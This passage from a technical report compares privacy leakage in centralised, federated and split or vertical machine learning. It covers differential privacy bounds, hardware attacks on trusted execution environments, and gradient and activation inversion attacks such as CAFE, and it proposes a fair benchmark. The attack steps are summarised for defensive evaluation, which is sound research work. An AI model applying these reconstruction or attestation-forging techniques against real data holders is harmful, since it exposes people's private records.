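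| Who adds the noise | Most one customer can change | Noise added | Typical error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector, to the mean | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Shop, to each value | 1 | 4.85 | 4.85/√1,000 ≈ 0.15 |

If the true mean is 0.4, the collector will usually publish a value between 0.39 and 0.41. Averaging the shop's noisy values could easily give 0.2 or 0.6. The shop would need a million customers to match the accuracy the collector gets from 1,000.

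The same difference appears in training. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that, with an epsilon of 1, the best accuracy for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with this method is 56.4%. With noise on each activation, Jin and colleagues got 10.3%, although they used a different network. The *End-to-End* paper's own method reaches 83.0%, but it protects only the images, not their labels. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% at the same epsilon for a network first trained on public photographs.

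Results on CIFAR-10 overstate how well the method works, because public photographs resemble the dataset's pictures of animals and vehicles. On EyePACS, a set of retina scans used to grade diabetic eye disease, Mokhtari and colleagues' best model scored about 0.70 with an epsilon of 1 and 0.79 with an epsilon of 3, where 0.5 is chance. The same network scored 0.84 without privacy. Privacy may lower the score by more than this comparison suggests, because the best published model without privacy scores 0.95.

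The noise also limits how well attacks can work. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of differential privacy with a parameter μ, the most one record can change the result, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. No membership attack can then score above Φ(μ/√2). In the spending example μ is about 0.21, so the limit is 0.56. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that bounds of a single form also cover the other attacks.

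Alrawajfeh and colleagues built PrivTab, a model for tables that condenses the training records into a noisy summary and predicts only from that summary. They attacked it using 1,014 records from a study of maternal health. For the most exposed record, attacks on two leading table models without privacy protection were right almost every time, while attacks on PrivTab were much closer to random guessing. PrivTab also took about 10 milliseconds to process a new table, compared with minutes for ordinary private training. Its accuracy advantage shrinks when the table is large or the privacy guarantee is weak.

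These guarantees usually apply to one record, and a person may have several. The mammography dataset in Knolle and colleagues' study has about 18 images per patient, so an epsilon of 1 for each image guarantees only an epsilon of about 18 for the patient. In their tests with an epsilon of 1 per record, some patients were more exposed than the limit for a single record allows. The collector can fix this by limiting each patient's total influence, which requires more noise.

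### Pooling data inside sealed hardware

Confidential computing lets companies pool their data without any of them seeing the combined data. The bank and the shop rent a server whose processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine so that the server's operator can't read it. Before sending anything, they ask for an attestation report, which is a statement, signed with a key in the chip, that identifies the software the machine has loaded. If that software is the training program they agreed on, each company encrypts its table and sends it, and the program releases only the finished model.

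When training runs inside a trusted execution environment, the companies have to trust the chip maker and the program instead of a collector. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) describes Intel's and AMD's versions as ready for production, and AMD's is available from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Both run ordinary software, so training can use the raw table without the heavy calculations that encrypted vertical training requires.

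In 2025, researchers broke this protection by placing a device between the server's memory and its socket. The attack, TEE.fail, needs equipment costing less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). It works because the processor always encrypts a given value at a given memory address the same way, so someone watching the encrypted traffic can see when values repeat and work out secrets from the pattern. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that a fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware.

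This attack requires opening the machine, so the bank shouldn't host the machine. A guarded data centre that belongs to neither company is safer, but the shop must also be sure that its data are going there. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, in some cases from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected computer look like a sealed one, and the shop would send it the whole table. Some attacks don't need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, cites a 2024 attack called WeSee that used malicious interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop and respond.

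Sealed hardware protects the data only during training. The trained model is as vulnerable to membership inference and reconstruction as any other, unless the training program also adds noise. If the bank receives the full model and its predictions, it can still solve for the shop's features as described earlier.

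## How do the three arrangements compare under the same conditions?

No study discussed here tests attacks on all three arrangements with the same data, network and attacker. We do know what each party receives, though, and only centralised training gives another company the shop's purchases in readable form. Whether activations reveal more than gradients depends on the network and on what the attacker already knows.

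| Observer | Centralised | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector or server | Every raw record, with the customer's identity | The full model and each client's update, or only the sum of the updates under secure aggregation | Usually no separate server; some systems have a coordinator that decrypts gradients or calculates scores |
| Active party (the bank) | Everything, if it is the collector | No such role, since every client has labels | Activations for each identified customer, in training and at every prediction |
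| Another passive party | Nothing, unless the collector passes it on | No such role, but every other client sees the shared model in each round | IDs of the shared customers, and gradients for its own activations |
| User of the model | Predictions, and sometimes the model | Predictions, and usually the model | Predictions, which need every party's help |

### One person at a time, or many at once

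Two customers have features (0.4, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.1). In centralised training, the collector sees these values next to the customers' names. In horizontal federated learning, a server that divides the gradients of a batch containing both customers gets 0.55 and 0.475, as in the earlier example, and doesn't know who was in the batch. In a vertical system where the shop's encoder subtracts the second feature from half of the first, the bank receives −0.5 for the first customer and 0.3 for the second. The bank knows which customer each value belongs to, but not how the shop calculated it.

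The shop can't average its outputs across customers before sending them, as Li and colleagues pointed out in their work on label leakage. Secure aggregation can add up several shops' outputs for the same customer, which hides each shop's contribution, but the total still describes one known person. In horizontal learning, the total combines data from many people.

This also explains why formal guarantees took so long to develop for vertical learning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) called them an open problem for split learning. In 2026, Jin and colleagues at Visa knew of no earlier system for general vertical learning that protected both the messages and the finished model.

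The shop's main advantage over a horizontal client is its secret encoder. Attackers did so badly when they knew only the architecture that Pasquini and colleagues seem too harsh in dismissing this secrecy as security through obscurity. However, attackers can get around it with substitute encoders trained on similar records. Secrecy also protects the shop less if it starts from a published model. Wang, Zhu and Li (*Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning*, 2025) found that an attacker knows more about the client than usual when the parties adapt Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose original weights anyone can download.

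Hospitals that use split learning on different patients face a further risk because they all run the same encoder. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* that a server colluding with one hospital would greatly weaken the protection of the others. Vertical learning largely avoids this risk because each shop has its own columns and its own encoder.

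The bank can use its own data on each customer to reject any reconstruction inconsistent with that data, which a horizontal server usually can't do. The bank also keeps receiving activations after training, whereas a horizontal client can make predictions without sending anything.

### Counting numbers per record

Li, Yan and colleagues compared the privacy of gradient sharing and split learning by assuming that the risk is proportional to how many numbers the server receives per record. A gradient contains one number per model weight, however many records went into it. A hospital that trains a model with N weights on n records therefore reveals N/n numbers per record in each round. In split learning, it reveals d numbers per record, where d is the number of activations. Under this assumption, gradient sharing carries less risk when n is greater than N/d.

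The result depends heavily on the size of the model and the client. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights. ResNet-20, which Zhu and colleagues attacked with SDAR, has only about 270,000, despite the higher number in its name. It sends 4,096 activations for each CIFAR-10 picture at the deepest cut reported earlier.

| Message | Numbers per record, 5,000 records | Numbers per record, 50 records |
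|---|---|---|
| Gradient of an 11-million-weight model | 2,200 | 220,000 |
| Gradient of ResNet-20 | 54 | 5,400 |
| Activations of ResNet-20 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

With the larger model, the break-even point is about 2,700 records. A large hospital would favour gradient sharing and a small clinic split learning.

The study's own figures don't clearly favour split learning, although it concludes that split learning offers more privacy. It simulated five hospitals. If they had equal shares of the training data, the counts for four of its datasets work out as follows:

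| Dataset | Records per hospital | Gradient numbers per record | Activations per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue images | 17,999 | 13 | about 2,300 |
| Abdominal scans | 6,916 | 34 | about 2,300 |
| Blood cell images | 2,392 | 98 | about 2,300 |
| Intensive care records | 6,000 | 260 | 128 |

Gradient sharing reveals far fewer numbers on all three image datasets. Li, Yan and colleagues base their preference partly on larger models. They calculate that if the cut layer had 512 outputs, a hospital would need more than 44,000 records to justify sharing the gradients of ResNet-50, which has over 23 million weights. But the pooling layer where they propose to cut has 2,048 outputs in ResNet-50, which lowers the threshold to about 11,000 records.

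### Why the count doesn't measure leakage

Li, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their count is not a rigorous measure of privacy. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so by this count, sending 4,096 activations would be less private than sending the picture itself.

How much a message reveals depends on whether different customers would have produced noticeably different messages, and whether the attacker can work backwards from the differences. A long message can therefore reveal very little. The image model ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights, and Valadi and colleagues recovered almost pure noise from its gradient for a single picture. But if an encoder outputs only the customer's spending, that short message reveals the feature exactly.

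*Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) proposes a measure closer to this idea. Fisher information describes how strongly a noisy message responds to a small change in the private value. If the shop sends half of a customer's spending plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the Fisher information is (0.5/0.1)² = 25. Any unbiased estimate of the spending, meaning one that is right on average for every level of spending, then has a mean squared error of at least 1/25, or 0.04.

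But an attacker's estimates can be biased. In the earlier example where spending had a standard deviation of 0.1, guessing the mean every time gave a mean squared error of only 0.01. The paper notes that many real attacks are biased because they use prior knowledge. A measure based on the message alone can't account for what the bank knew beforehand.

### Studies that put the methods side by side

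Pasquini and colleagues conclude that split learning "consistently leaks more information" than federated learning and makes attacks harder to detect. They base this judgement on how the two methods work, since they didn't attack both under the same conditions.

One attack on federated learning has also been adapted to split learning. A malicious client trains a generator to imitate another client's data, using the shared model to judge the imitations. In a test with ten honest clients, the attack produced convincing images of digits and faces. It recovers typical examples of a category rather than particular people's records. It also requires the client to choose labels and see the model's output, which the shop can't do.

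Two health studies trained several arrangements on the same data. Li, Yan and colleagues found that split learning on images was two to three percentage points less accurate than centralised training, with federated learning in between. The differences were smaller on patient records. They compared privacy only by argument and counting.

*Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (Akter, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares centralised, federated, split and hybrid training on three public health datasets, using the same training and test patients throughout. Its privacy test, designed only for split and hybrid training, measures whether an attacker can tell from a patient's activations that the patient was in the training data. The test therefore can't rank either method against gradient sharing. It is also of little use for judging vertical learning,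 where record matching already reveals who took part.

In split federated learning, each client sends both its activations and its encoder updates. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* that an attacker who can use both can completely reconstruct CIFAR-100 pictures. Adding enough noise to stop the attack reduced accuracy from 51% to 39%. They argue that the activations make reconstruction easier than with updates alone. This is plausible, but they don't report the same attack without the activations.

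Separate papers have attacked similar networks using either gradients or activations. Attacks mostly failed to reconstruct images from the gradients of modern image models, but *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) reports faithful reconstructions from the activations of ResNet, Swin Transformer and YOLO11, among others. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) reconstructed images from the activations of five networks. Other vision models produced largely the same outputs for these reconstructions as for the originals.

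This contrast suggests that activations are riskier to share than gradients, but the attackers had different information. The attackers in the activation studies could train on pictures paired with their activations, while the gradient attackers knew the model's weights but had no such examples. A bank that has only the shop's activations and a few column names is in a much weaker position than either activation attacker.

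### What a returned gradient adds to a guess

*Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2023) compares its attack with what the attacker could predict from its own data. A company's server sends activations to a customer's phone, the reverse of the usual flow. The phone adds private features, compares the prediction with a private label, and returns a gradient. In this report's terms, the phone is the active party and the server is a passive party that attacks it.

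The server has access to the phone's part of the model. It calculates the gradient that each possible combination of private features and label would produce, and picks the closest match. The census income data has 840 combinations, and checking them takes about 17 seconds per person.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of guesses of a category that are right with the share of its members that the attacker finds. A score of 1 is perfect. The baseline is the better of two predictions, one from the server's features and one from its activations.

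| Private feature | Baseline | With the gradient | With a noisy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Race | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Relationship | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Marital status | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The gradient reveals much more than the server could predict on its own, even if a stronger baseline would have narrowed the gap. The results were almost the same when many phones took part, because each phone still returned a separate gradient for every record.

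The attack worked less well when the phone held more features. With seven private features, the score was 0.81 for gender and 0.25 for race and marital status. On advertising data from the online marketplace Taobao, the attack recovered features that affected the model's predictions much more easily than one that didn't.

The last column is weak evidence that noise protects people. Its scores are below the baseline, so the server would have done better to ignore the gradient. An attacker who knew about the noise could start from the baseline and use the gradient only to improve on it. The noise was also only 1% of the clipping limit, which would probably correspond to an epsilon in the thousands.

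For the bank and the shop, the study mainly implies that a shop with the bank's model could recover some of the bank's features, but the shop doesn't have that model in the basic system. The study tests neither the shop's activations nor ordinary gradient sharing, so it can't show which leaks more.

### CAFE and the value of knowing who is in each batch

Averaging protects people less if the attacker knows whose records went into each average. *CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used this knowledge to recover 800 pictures from gradients averaged over batches as large as 100. The paper describes this as an attack on vertical learning, but its server sees more of the model than the bank does in a split system.

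In this set-up, several parties each hold part of every picture. They exchange intermediate results, calculate gradients for the model's weights, and upload those gradients to a server. The server, which knows all the weights and chooses which records go into each batch, carries out its attack in three steps.

The first step separates the gradients of individual records at the first dense layer. For simplicity, suppose there are three customers, the batches contain two each, and the server receives sums. The layer has one output, and the server sees the gradients of its bias and of one weight:

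| Customers in the batch | Bias gradient | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.30 |

Each customer appears twice, so the three bias gradients add up to 0.9. Subtracting the combined 0.4 for B and C leaves 0.5 for A. In the same way, the server gets 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C.

The second step recovers the layer's inputs. The same subtraction gives weight gradients of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.06, and dividing each by the matching bias gradient gives inputs of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. A single batch would have given only a mixture of these inputs. In logistic regression or a network with only dense layers, they are the customers' actual features, so no further step is needed.

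Image networks usually have convolutional layers before the first dense one, so the third step has to reconstruct the pictures. The server looks for pictures x̃ and labels ỹ that minimise

α‖∇L(x̃, ỹ) − g‖² + β TV(x̃) + γ Σ‖h(x̃) − ĥ‖²

Here g is the real gradient, ĥ is the layer inputs recovered in the second step, and h(x̃) is the layer inputs the invented pictures would produce. The middle term is the smoothness penalty from earlier attacks, applied only above a threshold. The numbers α, β and γ set the weight of each term.

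The last term matters most. Removing it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio on CIFAR-10 from 31.8 to 12.5 decibels, while removing the gradient term raised the ratio slightly, to 33.9. By this stage, the attack is essentially inverting activations with a known encoder.

The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels for 800 pictures divided among four parties. For pixel values from 0 to 1, 30 decibels corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.001. Linnaeus 5 is a set of photographs in five categories.

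| Batch size | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Linnaeus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 30.5 |
| 40 | 31.8 | 43.2 | 33.2 |
| 80 | 36.9 | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 29.2 |

Larger batches offered no consistent protection. At a batch size of 40, five earlier methods scored between 3.9 and 18.9 decibels on the same model.

These results depend on the weights staying the same while the server collects gradients. In the example, the server needs three batches for three customers. For 20,000 customers it would need at least 20,000 different batches, but ordinary training changes the weights after each batch. A server that kept sending out the same model would be breaking the protocol, and the other parties could notice.

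Jin, Chen and colleagues also attacked models during training. With small training steps, the reconstructions remained good, at about 31 decibels on all three datasets. Steps ten times as large reduced their quality to 25.2 decibels on CIFAR-10 and 23.6 on the digits. In one test, the attack reached 20.7 decibels while a digit classifier trained to 68% accuracy. The simple networks discussed earlier exceed 98% on the same dataset, so this test doesn't show how well the attack would work against a useful model.

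The parties can defend against the attack by uploading random gradients chosen to resemble the real ones. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the quality of the attacker's reconstructions from 28.7 to 7.7 decibels, but the attacker did not try to adapt to the defence.

In the basic split system, the bank knows who is in each batch but receives neither the encoder's weights nor their gradients, so it can't run CAFE as described. It also doesn't need CAFE's first two steps, because the shop already sends separate activations for each customer. CAFE is more relevant to systems in which a coordinator collects every party's weight gradients. It could also work in horizontal learning if the server learned which records each client had used.

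### A fair experiment

Published error rates differ for reasons that have little to do with the arrangement. Most gradient attacks target photographs, while the shop's data is a table. A model split after one linear layer leaks differently from one split after fifteen convolutional layers. The attacker has thousands of similar records in some studies and none in others, and many studies don't report the error of a simple guess for comparison.

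Whether a network trains on raw data or on extracted features can change how much its gradients leak. *Images in Motion?* (2025) found that gradients from a moderately complex classifier leaked data when it trained on raw images. When a separate network first turned the images into features, attackers could not reconstruct even the features from the gradients. Comparing a model that has a pretrained encoder with one that doesn't would therefore mostly measure the effect of the encoder.

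A fair test could use the credit card default data, which has 30,000 customers and 23 features:

1. Choose ten columns as the shop's private features and give the other 13 to the bank. Use 20,000 customers for training, 5,000 as possible example records, and 5,000 only for predictions.
2. Train the same network in all three arrangements: one encoder for each group of columns, and a top model. For horizontal learning, divide the training customers among ten banks that each hold all 23 columns.
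3. Check that the three models predict about equally well. A model that has learned less could look more private for that reason alone.
4. Give every attacker the same knowledge. Start with only column names and ranges, then add 50 known customers, and finally the 5,000 example records.
5. Run each attack with and without the 13 bank columns and the labels. Only the vertical attacker would normally have them, so the difference shows how much they contribute.
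6. Use the strongest attack for each kind of message, with the same computing budget, and let it adapt to any defence.

The horizontal tests should cover gradients from single customers, batches of 32 and a full pass through a bank's data, each with and without secure aggregation. The vertical tests should vary the encoder's depth and number of outputs, and include encoders that are known to the attacker and encoders that are secret. In centralised training, the collector's error is zero because it already holds the data, so the tests should use an outsider with the finished model as the attacker. The tests of the other two arrangements should also include a run where the attacker has only the model's predictions, to separate what the predictions reveal from what the training messages add.

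The baseline should be an imputation model trained on the same example records, with the same bank columns and labels, but no messages. When there are no example records, the attacker can only guess from the columns' ranges. For each private feature, the score is then

1 − (attack's MSE / baseline's MSE)

If the baseline has an error of 0.04 and the attack 0.01, using the messages has reduced the error by 75%. A score of zero means the messages didn't help, and a negative score means the attacker would have done better without them. The researchers should also report the result for the most exposed 1% of customers.

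A horizontal attacker must also work out whose records it has reconstructed, because they come without names. The researchers should count a customer as exposed only if the attacker can link a record to that person, for example by using the 13 bank columns. They shouldn't match each reconstruction to the nearest real customer, because this would give the attacker information it doesn't have. They should test malicious attackers in separate runs and record how often the other parties could have detected them.
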